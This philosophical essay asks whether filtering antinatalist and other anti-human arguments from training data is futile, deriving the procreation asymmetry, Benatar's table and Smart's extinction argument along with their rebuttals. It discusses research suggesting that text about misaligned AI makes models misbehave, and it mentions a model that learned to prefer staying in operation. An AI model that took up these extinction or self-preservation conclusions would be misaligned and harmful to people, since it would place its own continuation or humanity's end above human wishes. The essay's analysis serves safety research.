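# Would a capable AI rederive anti-human arguments removed from its training data?

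## The proposal to filter anti-human arguments and the objection that AI would rederive them

An anti-human argument says that human beings should not exist or continue to exist, or that they do not matter. The main example here is antinatalism, which *Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption* (Häyry and Sukenick, 2024) describes as the view that assigns a negative value to reproduction. Stronger versions hold that bringing a person into existence is wrong, or always harms that person. Another argument holds that the world contains so much suffering that destroying it would be a kindness. *When has the world ever been net positive*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a milder form, in which extinction starts to look like mercy if life produces more misery than joy. A third argument treats humans as a blight on nature. Les Knight, the founder of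 the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, believes that the best thing people can do for the planet is stop having children, according to The Independent's *Elon Musk: AI could pose existential risk if it becomes ‘anti-human’* (2023).

AI companies train language models on huge collections of human writing, which include anti-human arguments. Some people would remove these arguments before training. The common objection is that the arguments are so short that a capable system would work them out unaided, so removing them achieves nothing. Whether this objection is right depends a good deal on what "achieves nothing" means, and on how many things have to happen before a model that can produce an argument harms anyone.

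### How text shapes a model, and how to filter it

Developers first pretrain a language model by training it to predict what comes next in a large amount of text. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* (2025), by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, divides the next stage, post-training, into two parts. In one, researchers reinforce answers that fit the values they want, such as honesty or a refusal to help with bombs. In the other, the model works on problems with correct answers, such as those in coding or mathematics, and the training reinforces whatever strategies succeed.

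Filtering means removing chosen documents or passages from the training text before the model learns from it. Unlearning means changing a model that has already learned the material so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. The difference matters for evidence because traces of the material may survive unlearning, whereas a model trained on filtered text has seen none of it except what the filter missed.

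Antonio Clarke (2024), in *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up*, described how a developer might filter training text for ideas as well as abusive language. An existing language model scores each piece of text from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to show an undesirable property. The developer discards everything above a high threshold, and the model rewrites pieces between that threshold and a lower one to remove the offending part and keep the rest. Clarke's example is deception, but the developer can choose any property, including "argues that humanity should end". Clarke put the extra computing at about 4.3% of the training cost of a model like GPT-3, and had not yet trained a model on the filtered text. Clarke concedes that a model that has read no deceptive language may be worse at detecting deception. By the same reasoning, a model that has read no antinatalism might be a poor judge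 of it.

In June 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, proposed editing training text on a far larger scale. Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025) reported that he planned to use a new version of Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retrain on the rewritten version. His complaint there was about errors and omissions, not anti-human arguments.

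The case for filtering rests on the claim that models learn tendencies as well as facts from text. *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025) argues that a model that learns to predict essays about powerful AI with bad goals becomes more likely to adopt bad goals. TurnTrout is the pen name of Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind. A commenter under the post noted that Anthropic researchers had written fictional scenarios about a misbehaving AI for an experiment, and that an early version of Claude 4 later mentioned "Jones Foods", the chicken company in those scenarios, as though it were real. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested the general idea under controlled conditions and found that the mix of text about AI affects how often models choose misaligned answers.

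All of this concerns text about AI. Filtering anti-human arguments applies the same idea to another subject. It rests on a guess, though a reasonable one, that a model trained on many well-made cases for human extinction will be more likely to treat extinction as a respectable option.

One could also object that if one of the arguments were sound, it would be wrong to hide it. The philosopher William D'Alessandro's *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* gives grounds for rejecting this objection. An AI that follows a plausible moral theory can still endanger people, and D'Alessandro argues that safety should come first when it conflicts with morality over catastrophic harm. One reason is that safety measures, unlike extinction, can usually be reversed.

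### The objection

The general objection is that a real general intelligence will be able to reason and to keep learning after training, so it will quickly rediscover any concept its developers left out. Developers could prevent this only by withholding those abilities, which they won't do in practice because it would make the system far less useful. On this view, filtering helps only while systems are weak.

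Two commenters under Turner's post raised versions of this objection. Raemon expected that an AI would rediscover the filtered material as it reached superhuman competence. David James asked how an AI's ignorance of deception could last, even if developers had removed every form of it from the training text.

People who raise the objection tend to apply it to concepts in general or to deception. Extending it to anti-human arguments in some ways strengthens it. Instructions for making a pathogen depend on laboratory measurements, so a system trained without those measurements would struggle to rederive the instructions. An argument against having children, by contrast, needs little beyond ordinary thoughts about pain, happiness and consent, and no filter could remove those from human writing without making the rest useless for training.

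Musk has treated at least the last step as very short. *Elon Musk warns AI could lead to human extinction* (The Star, 2023) quotes him as saying on Joe Rogan's podcast that year that, for anyone who starts to think humans are bad, "the natural conclusion is humans should die out". He was worried about programmers with extinctionist values, not filters, but his remark points to a difficulty for filtering. A document can express the premise (people are ruining the planet) without drawing the conclusion, and a filter designed to remove the argument would let that document through.

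The closest thing to a claim about antinatalism itself is a thought experiment in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2017). He imagines a superintelligence that is better than humans at everything, including moral reasoning, and fully respects human interests. It establishes that conscious creatures on Earth suffer much more than they can notice. It also finds that suffering is not just negative happiness, because suffering has an urgency that happiness lacks. It sees this difference dimly reflected in the common intuition that helping a person in pain matters more than making a happy person happier. It infers that minimising suffering takes priority over maximising joy. It then concludes that, because nobody can suffer from their own non-existence, non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on the planet, and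 it decides to act accordingly.

Metzinger writes that antinatalism could arise in such an agent "as a qualitatively new insight", but this is poor evidence that an AI would rederive arguments filtered from its training data, because the imagined system has the whole internet as its database, including the antinatalist literature. Metzinger also says that the scenario is not a prediction and gives it no probability. The conclusion depends on a factual premise about how much creatures suffer, which Metzinger allows might be false. In an alternative version, the same benevolent machine helps people change their own brains until their lives are worth living.

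Turner (TurnTrout) replied that Raemon and James had misread the proposal. Its premise is that training an AI on sentences saying that AI deceives may make it more apt to deceive, whether or not it eventually learns that deception exists. He compares this to training a model on more mathematics than code, which does not hide code from the model. Turner grants that a clever enough model might work out that its developers had removed, say, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of advanced AI. He does not know whether the model would then shift its behaviour towards Bostrom's assumptions, but suspects it would not. He suggests an experiment in which researchers add a summary of the book to the training text of some models and measure the difference.

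Raemon clarified that the prediction was about a later, stronger AI, which would rediscover the bias as well as the knowledge. Raemon thought the two of them probably agreed about near-term models, and did not think it mattered much whether an AI of less than human intelligence deceives. Predicting that the bias will return is a much bolder claim than the general objection. It is close to a truism that a good reasoner will find an argument, but the exchange gives no reason why it would also acquire the bias that the removed text would have given it.

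*Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise*, a survey, takes a position between the two. Its author suspects that very capable models will often fill narrow gaps in technical knowledge, so removing dangerous facts may work less well on them. Shifting a model's starting expectations about how an AI behaves should still help, because "priors affect Bayesians of any capability level". A prior is the probability that a reasoner gives a claim before looking at the evidence, and a Bayesian is a reasoner who multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence. Suppose two equally skilled reasoners start at odds of 1 to 10 and 1 to 100 (the figures are invented). Evidence that favours the claim by a factor of 5 moves the first to 1 to 2, or about 33%, and the second to 1 to 20, or about 5%. Greater skill would not close that gap, but much more evidence would, since a factor of 100,000 would leave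 both practically certain. The survey also acknowledges that a more capable AI presumably takes in more evidence during training, so a favourable prior may not help it for as long.

### Three ways back

A model can still acquire a removed argument in three ways. The filter may have missed some text that contains it. The model may encounter the argument after filtering, in a user's prompt, a search result or later training text. Or the model may rederive it, which means reaching it by reasoning from the text that remains, without having read it anywhere.

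In practice the first and last of these overlap. One comment under Turner's post describes an attempt to trace which training passages had pushed a model towards saying that it would prefer to remain in operation. The most influential passage was a script about HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The next was about a man dying of thirst who sits face to face with a snake. A filter for stories about rebellious computers would remove the HAL script but miss the passage about the man and the snake. Self-preservation appears throughout human writing, and a model can learn the idea there and apply it to itself.

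Still, a developer would have to address each route differently. A better classifier reduces missed text. Controlling what a deployed system reads reduces re-encounter but makes the system somewhat less useful. No change to the training data can rule out rederivation unless it removes the premises. Evidence about one route is also not evidence about another. For example, a model that recovers an argument after a user pastes in half of it has not rederived the argument.

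### Four stages, and what "moot" means

A model has to go through four stages before rederivation leads to harm. It has to be able to derive the argument, derive it unprompted while doing other work, accept the conclusion as true or as a reason for action, and then act on it.

Each stage can fail even if the previous one succeeds. Many people can recite the steps of Metzinger's argument without believing its conclusion. An AI could also accept the conclusion without acting on it. D'Alessandro makes a similar distinction for moral rules in general. An AI might be able to tell right from wrong, yet give moral permissibility a weight of 0.2 in its decisions and the efficient use of resources a weight of 0.8. Acting on the argument can also mean different things. Metzinger notes that antinatalists generally do not call for killing anyone, but think people should not have children. A model that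 agreed with them might only discourage a user from having a child, rather than try to end humanity.

Filtering is pointless, then, only if a model is about as likely to end up acting on the argument with filtering as without it. That likelihood is the product of four probabilities, each conditional on the model having passed the earlier stages. The numbers below are invented and only illustrate the arithmetic. For the unfiltered model, "derive" includes remembering the argument.

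| Stage | Unfiltered | Filtered, case A | Filtered, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able to derive the argument | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Derives it unprompted | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Accepts it | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Acts on it | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Product | 0.002 | 0.0004 | 0.002 |

In the first row, the filtered model is certain to be able to derive the argument, which is the most the general objection could claim. In case A the risk still falls to a fifth of what it was, from 0.2% to 0.04%, because the filtered model brings the argument up less often and is less likely to be persuaded by it. Filtering therefore still makes a difference, but whether that reduction is worth a few per cent of the training budget is a separate question.

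Case B is less favorable to filtering. A filter that removes antinatalist essays will probably also remove many replies to them, since the replies quote the essays. Suppose a model that derives the argument without having seen the replies is more easily convinced by it. The loss at the third stage then cancels the gain at the second, so the filter costs money and brings no benefit, and with slightly worse numbers it would do harm.

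To show that filtering is moot, an objector has to address the lower rows. Raemon's claim does so, because a system that rediscovers the bias along with the knowledge would have roughly the same numbers in every row. The AI Futures Project reaches a similar conclusion without appealing to rederivation. It thinks that pretraining has only a minority influence on a model's values and that both parts of post-training matter much more, which would make acceptance and action depend little on what the filter removed. On this view, filtering could be close to moot even for a model too weak to derive the argument. The project adds that if experiments prove it wrong, the remedy is to clean the data, not to stop people writing.

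## How many steps it takes to derive the procreation asymmetry and its relatives

The objection to filtering assumes that anti-human arguments are short, which we can check by deriving them. Most people think it would be wrong to have a child who was certain to live in agony. Hardly anyone thinks a couple does wrong by not having a child who would have been happy. The philosopher Jeff McMahan named this pair of judgements "the Asymmetry", and others call it the procreation asymmetry. According to McMahan's *Problems of Population Theory* (1981), a life worse than no life at all gives "a strong moral reason for not bringing him into existence", whereas a life worth living gives "no (or only a relatively weak) moral reason for bringing him into existence", and the qualification in brackets is important.

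McMahan thought that the Asymmetry agreed with common sense. Benatar, in *Every Conceivable Harm* (2012), says that almost all the philosophers who have written about future people accept it. He is the best-known academic antinatalist and builds on the Asymmetry, so one might discount his claim, but even opponents of the Asymmetry find it intuitive. Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, quotes the philosopher John Broome, who argued against the intuition for almost fifteen years and admits that he still feels it strongly. Some people do reject it. David Spurrett, one of Benatar's critics, points to religious believers who think God has commanded them to multiply, and to nationalists who want more children for the nation. Benatar answers that neither group is having children for the children's sake, which seems right.

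### Deriving the Asymmetry

The standard source is Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*. Jan Narveson wanted to defend utilitarianism, the theory that judges acts by their effects on happiness, against the complaint that it obliges people to have as many happy children as they can. He starts from two everyday duties: not to inflict suffering, and to relieve suffering where it exists. The second has the form "for every person, if that person is suffering, help". You can break a duty of that form only if somebody is suffering and you have failed to help them. The derivation takes four lines:

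1. People ought to prevent misery when they can.
2. Someone breaks a duty only if there is an actual person whom they have failed.
3. A couple who knowingly have a miserable child have failed an actual person.
4. A couple who do not have a happy child have failed nobody, because there is no child.

The first half of the Asymmetry follows from lines 1 and 3, and the second half from lines 2 and 4. Narveson points out that the childless couple would do nothing wrong even if there were a duty to make everyone as happy as possible, since they haven't made any actual person less happy than they could have. He compares this to promising, where people ought to keep the promises they make, but nobody thinks they ought to make as many as possible. He also imagines a king who tells his subjects that their happiness is about to rise because a city of very happy Martians will soon join the country. Average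 happiness would go up, but no existing subject would be any happier.

The derivation is easier to follow than to produce, because other principles sound much like line 2 but don't yield the asymmetry. McMahan found two of them when reviewing later work in which Narveson defended the same position. One is that conceiving a child neither benefits nor harms the child. This explains why nobody has to create happy people, but it also removes the reason not to create miserable ones. The other is that every duty is owed to someone. It can't explain a duty not to have a miserable child, because if a couple refrain, the person they would have owed it to never exists. McMahan thinks Narveson needs the requirement that a wrong act have a complainant, somebody who is or will be worse off because of it. A model working from scratch could easily pick the wrong principle, but it would probably detect the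 mistake, because it could test principles against the verdicts people give in the two cases until one fitted.

Narveson comes very close to antinatalism. He remarks that if there were a duty to make everyone as happy as possible, people would break it by having any child they could foresee would be less happy than that, which describes a great many children. He takes this as a reason to doubt that the duty exists. At the end of the paper, he concludes that on utilitarian grounds a universe with people in it isn't morally better than one without.

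### What a filter could remove

No filter could remove line 1, which appears in nursing manuals, criminal law and most of what parents tell small children about hitting. Line 3 is little more than a description, and anyone who writes about whether carriers of a painful inherited disease should have children assumes it. A developer who deleted all such text would get a model with little understanding of why suffering matters, which is surely worse than a model trained on Benatar.

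Lines 2 and 4 look more promising, since people seldom state them outside philosophy. A filter could probably catch most sentences saying that not being born wrongs nobody, but people constantly act on the idea without stating it. Benatar observes that we are sad for distant strangers who suffer but not for the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island. Broome, in another passage that Frick quotes, notes that saving a life on the roads usually leads to many descendants being born. Their combined well-being far exceeds that of the person saved, but nobody counts it when deciding what a safer road is worth. This pattern would appear often in training data that included cost-benefit reports and ordinary novels.

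A filter can remove the specialist material: the name "the Asymmetry", Benatar's table (discussed below), and the essays that bring lines 1 to 4 together. Without this material, a model might be slower to connect the lines, but it would still have all of them.

### Adding risk

The Asymmetry only rules out having children who would be miserable. Antinatalism follows once one adds that no parent can be certain. Suppose a child has a 5% chance of a life worth −20 and a 95% chance of a life worth +10, where zero marks a life neither better nor worse than none. (These figures are only for illustration.) If everything counts, the expected value of having the child is

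0.05 × (−20) + 0.95 × 10 = −1 + 9.5 = +8.5.

If happiness gives no reason to create anyone, the second term drops out and the score is −1. Having no child scores zero, so the couple should go ahead if happiness counts, but not otherwise. When happiness doesn't count, the score stays below zero however small the risk. At odds of one in a million, it is −0.00002.

For humanity as a whole, some miserable lives are practically certain. A billion births at the original odds would include about 50 million of them, and the happiness of the other 950 million people would not offset them. The philosopher Nils Holtug has used a case of this kind against the Asymmetry. Suppose the last people on Earth can either repopulate it or let humanity die out, and will be equally happy either way. The Asymmetry would require them to let humanity die out, because a few of their billions of descendants would surely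 be miserable.

Deriving antinatalism from the Asymmetry takes one more premise and a line of arithmetic. Vetter (1969) had already concluded, in *The production of children as a problem of utilitarian ethics*, that it is morally preferable to have no children, considering only the potential child's utility.

However, the −1 is only a reason against having the child, and the parents' own wish for a child might outweigh it (though Vetter still thought childlessness was the better course). It also depends on ignoring happiness completely, whereas McMahan's words in brackets allow happiness to provide a weak reason. If happiness counts at a fraction *w* of its full weight, the expected value becomes −1 + 9.5*w*, which is positive when *w* is above about 0.105. Someone who gives happiness an eighth of the weight of misery would therefore have no objection to this couple's having a child. The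 argument from risk needs the strict version of the Asymmetry, and it is far from clear that common sense supports that version rather than the weak one.

### Whether the good in a life can offset the bad

The strict version also implies that there is a reason against having a child who is sure to be happy, because even a very good life contains some pain. If pain counts against creating a life and pleasure doesn't count in favour, a life with 13 units of pleasure and 3 of pain scores −3. McMahan (2009) points out in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist* that this would create a presumption against having children at all. Parents could rebut it only by citing the good that the child would do for other people, which would make having children an "essentially selfish activity", a conclusion that hardly anyone who accepts the Asymmetry believes.

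The way out is to let the good things in a life cancel the bad things in it, but not to count any surplus good as a reason to create that life. A life then scores its net value if that is below zero, and 0 otherwise. The life with 13 of good and 3 of bad scores 0 instead of −3 or +10. McMahan thinks common sense must rest on assumptions like these, which he calls "strikingly ad hoc". He could not say why goods should be able to cancel harms but never count in favour of creating anyone.

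Nebel (2019), in *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, offers a possible explanation of how a bad life can be worse than never existing although a good one isn't better. It begins with conditional desires. A man may want his house to go to his children if he dies next week. He would rather survive than die and have it go to somebody else, but he doesn't want to die so that his children can inherit. Nebel suggests that many of the goods in a life are likewise worth having on the condition that one exists. He holds that a good life can't be ranked against non-existence, which is different from saying that they are equally good, and he rejects the charge that this leads to antinatalism.

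Whether cancelling answers the argument from risk depends on whether a couple applies the rule before or after averaging over the possible lives. If they apply it to each life first, the −20 stays, the +10 becomes 0, and the average is 0.05 × (−20) + 0.95 × 0 = −1, which gives them a reason to stay childless. If they average first, they get +8.5, which the rule turns into 0, so they may have a child or not, as they like.

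There is an argument for each order. Parents average first when they decide for children they already have, for instance when they agree to an operation that will probably help but might do harm. But a child who ends up at −20 gets nothing from the good lives it might have had, and that child is the complainant line 2 requires. None of the premises so far settles the order, so a model could reach either conclusion without making a mistake.

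### Benatar's table

Benatar's own argument doesn't need risk. He holds that coming into existence always harms a person, however good the life, and Benatar supports this by comparing pain and pleasure in two scenarios. Here is the comparison for a life with 10 units of pleasure and 3 of pain:

| | The person exists | The person never exists | Which is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | 3 units: bad | None: good | Never existing, by 3 |
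| Pleasure | 10 units: good | None: "not bad" | Neither |

Pleasure is good for the person who has it, but Benatar denies that it is an advantage over having no pleasure when nobody exists to miss it. The second row therefore contributes nothing, and never existing is better by 3. For a life with *P* units of pleasure and *N* units of pain, the advantage of existing is 0 − *N*, so no amount of pleasure changes the verdict. David Boonin, another critic, imagines a Lucky Child with a million units of pleasure and 100 of pain. By Benatar's reckoning, even this child would have been better off never existing. The one exception is a life with no pain. Campbell Brown's reply to Benatar quotes him as saying that we should be indifferent between such a life and never existing.

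Only the "not bad" cell isn't obvious. Most people would put a zero there, so the pleasure row would be 10 against 0. Existing would then gain 10 and lose 3, leaving the life 7 ahead. Benatar rejects the zero because by "not bad" he means not worse than the pleasure would have been, and a zero beside a 10 implies that it is worse. His position is consistent, but it amounts to saying that the pleasures of life never give existence an advantage, which is most of what he set out to show.

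Benatar argues that the table is the best explanation of four judgements that most people share. One is the Asymmetry, and another is the contrast between distant sufferers and the empty island. The third is that it is strange to say you are having a child for the child's own benefit, but not strange to avoid having one because the child would suffer. The fourth is that parents can regret, for a suffering child's sake, that they had it, but nobody can regret, for the sake of a happy child who never existed, that they didn't have it.

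Because Benatar argues that his view is the best explanation, critics can answer with rival explanations. Thaddeus Metz proposes that people may create a life if, and only if, it would be worth continuing once begun. Benatar replies that this restates the Asymmetry rather than explaining it, and doesn't explain the island case. Skott Brill challenges Benatar's analogy between Sick, who often falls ill but recovers quickly, and Healthy, who never falls ill but lacks the ability to recover quickly. The ability is good for Sick, but Healthy is no worse off without it. Brill objects that quick recovery is good only as a means, while pleasure is good in itself. Benatar answers that "pleasure is good in itself" may mean that it is good for beings to have pleasure, or that it is good for there to be beings who have it, and he accepts only the first. He asks whether it is really worse that there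 are no "shmersons", imaginary beings who would get enormous pleasure from putting their fingers in their ears, and a reader who thinks it is even slightly worse rejects his table.

A model could reinvent Benatar's table quickly, but defending it would take longer. The model would have to show that the table explains the four judgements better than any alternative does, which philosophers have disputed since Benatar first published it.

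The table also implies only that coming into existence is a harm, not how large a harm. A single pinprick would make a long and happy life a harm, but a tiny one. Benatar accepts that the table alone does not establish antinatalism, so he also argues that human lives are much worse than people believe. Magnusson (2019) concludes that the case for antinatalism depends on this second argument and that the table is both unnecessary and unsuccessful. If that is right, Benatar's antinatalism, like the conclusion of Metzinger's scenario, rests on a factual claim about how bad lives are.

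### Smart's reply to Popper

The shortest argument for an anti-human conclusion starts from a principle about suffering and doesn't involve procreation. Karl Popper had proposed that people should aim at the "least amount of avoidable suffering for all" instead of the greatest happiness. R. N. Smart replied in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), which is well under a thousand words long. He imagines a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Unless the ruler uses it, there will be some suffering before everyone now alive has died, so under Popper's principle the ruler has a duty to use it. Smart adds that the same reasoning applies to individual murder, since a man's future toothaches and illnesses will usually outweigh "the brief misery of the stiletto in his back".

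Smart meant this as a refutation. He argues that using the weapon would be wicked, so a principle that demands it must be wrong, and that ordinary utilitarianism can explain the wickedness by the happiness the ruler would destroy. He admits that the example doesn't quite work against Popper, who had two further principles, "Tolerate the tolerant" and "No tyranny", because someone who blows up the world presumably counts as a tyrant. Smart answers that tyranny is wrong because it leads to misery in the long run, and after the explosion there would be no long run. He thinks someone who takes the rule about suffering seriously should let it override the other two.

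No developer would filter out the claim that reducing suffering matters. Aid agencies and animal shelters exist to reduce suffering and write a great deal about it. Smart's conclusion requires that reducing suffering be the *only* thing that matters. A model could easily add "only", perhaps by carelessly turning a worthy aim into a rule. But anyone who then works out what the ruler should do has an excellent reason to remove the word.

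### From having no children to killing people

Smart's ruler kills everybody, whereas the Asymmetry and Benatar's table lead at most to the advice not to have children. Janaway, who writes on Schopenhauer and antinatalism, stresses that Benatar compares existing with never existing. Benatar does not argue that it is always better for people who exist to stop existing, or that anyone has a general duty to end lives. If everyone took his advice, humanity would die out through a lack of births rather than through killing, and he would think its extinction a good thing.

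The crucial cell in the table rates absent pleasure "not bad" because nobody exists to miss it, but a living person does exist to miss it. If a woman has 10 units of pleasure and 3 of pain still to come, death would spare her the pain but deprive her of the pleasure, leaving her 7 units worse off. Benatar thinks death is bad partly for this reason and partly because it annihilates the person, which may be a further misfortune.

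Matti Häyry once put a hard case to Benatar. The last human on Earth is dying and has a healthy guinea pig called Marzipan, who will be miserable alone. Häyry expected Benatar to approve of killing Marzipan painlessly. Benatar objected because she could still lead a normal life for some time.

Some philosophers think Benatar can't hold this position. If lives are as bad as his second argument claims, most people may have more like 3 units of pleasure and 10 of pain ahead of them, so death would spare them 7 on balance. Sullivan-Bissett (2022), in *Better to return whence we came*, argues that the human predicament as Benatar describes it is a fate worse than death, so his antinatalism leads to pro-mortalism, the view that it is better to cease to exist. Benatar can answer that annihilation is bad enough to outweigh this benefit, though he would then have to explain how bad it is. Still, pro-mortalism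 is a claim about what is good for a person, and getting from "she would be better off dead" to "someone else may kill her" requires ignoring what she wants.

The gap is much narrower for a reasoner who adds up harms across everybody and picks the smallest total. Suppose, again only for illustration, that death harms each of 8 billion people by 7 units, or 56 billion in all, and that killing them prevents 100 billion future births at 3 units of harm each, or 300 billion. Killing them then results in far less total harm, even though it is bad for every victim. Benatar's table doesn't rule this out, but the moral rule against killing people to improve a total does. That rule would be just as hard to filter out as the rule against causing misery, because both belong to everyday morality.

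### Rebuttals from the same premises

The most doubtful line in the derivation of the Asymmetry is the second, that a wrong act needs somebody whom it has failed. Benatar brought out the problem in a reply to Rivka Weinberg, who had tried to explain the Asymmetry by saying that only people who exist at some point have interests. If you create a miserable person, there is somebody with a complaint, and if you don't create a happy person, there isn't. But it is equally true that if you do create a happy person, there is somebody who has benefited, and that if you don't create a miserable one, there isn't. The verdict depends on which of these facts count:

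| What counts | Creating a miserable person | Creating a happy person |
|---|---|---|
| Only complaints | Reason against | No reason for |
| Only benefits | No reason against | Reason for |
| Both | Reason against | Reason for |

Benatar concludes that Weinberg needs something like his own table to justify counting only complaints. Those who doubt his table can just as well conclude that both should count.

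Counting both equally leads to what McMahan calls the Total View, the view that what matters is total happiness minus total misery. It is at least as easy to reach as the Asymmetry, since it treats good and bad alike. It also gives the couple their +8.5. But it has awkward consequences too. McMahan notes that it would normally make it wrong to stay childless, and that it can favour a larger population in which everyone is worse off. For example, 1,000 people at 100 units each make 100,000, while 200,000 people with lives barely worth living, at 1 unit each, make 200,000. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion.

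The Total View doesn't make existing people safe either. Knutsson argues that theories such as traditional utilitarianism face arguments at least as persuasive as the one Smart used against Popper. If an agent killed everyone and replaced them with happier beings, total wellbeing would rise. A model that used the Total View to reject antinatalism would therefore be accepting the premise of another anti-human argument.

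Another way to rebut the argument is to grant that complaints matter and test line 2 on a new case. Suppose a woman has a temporary condition that would cause any child she conceived now to have a disability. If she waits, she will have a different child without the disability. Nearly everyone thinks she should wait. But if she doesn't, her child will have no complaint as long as its life is worth living, because it would never have existed if she had waited. Line 2 therefore implies that she has done nothing wrong. McMahan raises this case against Narveson, and any reasoner who can produce line 2 ought to be able to test it on similar cases.

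Frick tries to keep the Asymmetry while also getting the woman's case right. He compares having a child to making a promise. People do nothing wrong if they make no promise or if they make one and keep it, but they do wrong if they make one and break it. Frick argues that people's reasons to give someone a good life are likewise conditional on that person's existing. Having no child or a happy child is fine, but having a miserable child violates a standard that wouldn't have applied if the parents had had no child. He maintains that this view doesn't commit anyone to antinatalism and is compatible with caring about humanity's long-term survival.

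*Against Conditional Beneficence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Frick's account supplies reasons to avoid lives that go badly but none to bring about lives that go well, and that Frick assumes this without arguing for it. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, find his account more plausible than its predecessors but criticise how it explains the Asymmetry.

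Benatar's critics disagree about where his argument goes wrong. Piller (2022), in *Benatar's Anti-Natalism*, thinks all four cells of Benatar's table can be true but that the argument relies on an ambiguity that makes it invalid. Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, also accepts the table's asymmetry but denies that it is better never to have been. Brown derives rankings he finds dubious from Benatar's view. Two painless lives, one with 1 unit of pleasure and one with 1,000, give a simple example. If we should be indifferent between each of them and never existing, it seems we should also be indifferent between the two lives, but plainly we shouldn't be.

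McMahan, who named the asymmetry, eventually gave up its strict version. In *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, McMahan (2013) argues that giving someone a life well worth living benefits them, even though they would not have been worse off otherwise, and that there is a moral reason to confer such benefits. For the couple with the 5% risk, a reason of just over a tenth of full strength was enough.

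The objection to filtering is mostly right about the length of the arguments. A capable model could derive the Asymmetry, the argument from risk and Smart's argument in a few steps each, using premises that would survive any tolerable filter. Benatar's table is the exception, because its fourth cell needs a long defence. But the premises don't require anyone to count complaints and ignore benefits, to give happiness no weight, or to treat a reason against having children as permission to kill. The reply that happiness counts as well takes one step, while Frick's reply took a dissertation, 47 years after Narveson had compared having children to making promises. A model that had read neither the arguments nor the replies would immediately find the first reply, which leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, but would have to work much harder to find Frick's.

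## How often people have reached these arguments independently

If the arguments are only a few steps from premises that nearly everybody holds, people should have found them many times. People have been saying for about 2,500 years that it would be better never to have been born. In a Greek story, Silenus, the tutor of the wine god, tells King Midas that the best thing for human beings is not to be born and the next best is to die soon. Häyry and Sukenick find the same thought in Theognis, Sophocles and Euripides, and later in Cicero and Seneca. In the Hebrew Bible, Job and Jeremiah curse the day of their birth, and Ecclesiastes ranks the person who has not yet existed above both the living and the dead. In eleventh-century Syria, the poet al-Ma'arri asked for a tombstone reading "This is my father's crime against me, which I myself committed against none."

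Fewer of these discoveries were independent than it seems. Cicero keeps the Greek order of best and second best, so he was almost certainly repeating the Greeks. Mani, whose followers thought it unkind to bring more souls into a dark world, deliberately built his religion from older ones, and the medieval Cathars inherited much of his teaching. Al-Ma'arri wrote in a culture that had translated a great deal of Greek philosophy. Job is more likely to be independent of the Greeks. Buddhism teaches that birth leads to suffering, but it stops short of antinatalism. Häyry and Sukenick, following the philosopher Masahiro Morioka, explain that souls which have not yet reached nirvana need to be reborn, so universal childlessness would prevent them from reaching it. A cautious count might be three or four independent origins, which is still enough to show that the sentiment comes easily to people.

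Most of these passages are laments rather than arguments. Lo Sapio (2024), in *Antinatalist Procreationism and Humanity's Cosmic Significance*, says that the verses of Sophocles and Theognis did not develop into modern antinatalism and lack its focus and formality. Some other early writers came closer to making an argument. A Cynic letter from the first century CE advises against having children and answers the objection that humanity would die out by saying this would be no sadder than the end of flies and wasps. Al-Ma'arri called procreation a sin and thought it better for a people to perish than to multiply.

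Neither needed the Asymmetry, because the simplest argument for antinatalism has always relied on the premise that life is bad. Al-Ma'arri believed that his children would have been miserable, so he had no reason to ask whether anyone has a duty to create happy children.

Arthur Schopenhauer built a system on this premise. He held that wanting is a kind of suffering, that satisfaction soon gives way to new wants or to boredom, and that life is therefore bad by nature, not just through bad luck. In 1851 he asked whether humanity would continue if people had children by reason alone, or whether compassion would make them spare the next generation. In 1903 a German writer using the name Kurnig called abstaining from procreation a duty, and in 1933 the Norwegian philosopher Peter Wessel Zapffe urged people to be infertile and leave the earth silent. Zapffe had his own theory, that human consciousness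 has evolved beyond what people can bear. But these arguments are better described as one tradition than as separate discoveries, because Kurnig and Zapffe both wrote in a Europe where Schopenhauer was famous, and Schopenhauer himself quoted the Greek laments.

### What counts as an independent discovery

Sociologists of science call a discovery that several people make independently a "multiple". Examples in Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* include calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 multiples. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor.

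When several people find an idea without contact with each other, whatever they had in common was probably sufficient to produce it, whereas a single discovery may be due to luck or a rare mind. The chemist and physicist Henry Cavendish made many discoveries that remained unknown after his death, and other people made them again. *Classics in Historiography of Science* uses his case to explain the sociologist Robert Merton's 1961 claim that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, the discoveries that need a special explanation are those made only once.

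Merton (1963) argues in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that a discovery becomes nearly inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and a fair number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. People who say that an AI would surely rederive antinatalism usually mention only the accumulated knowledge and tools.

Historians know who succeeded, but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed, so a list of multiples can't show how many people must search before success is likely. Computer models that reproduce the historical pattern of multiples equally well give different estimates of how many ideas everybody missed. Merton also cautions that people have sometimes arrived at the same error independently, so an anti-human argument could be unsound even if many people had invented it separately.

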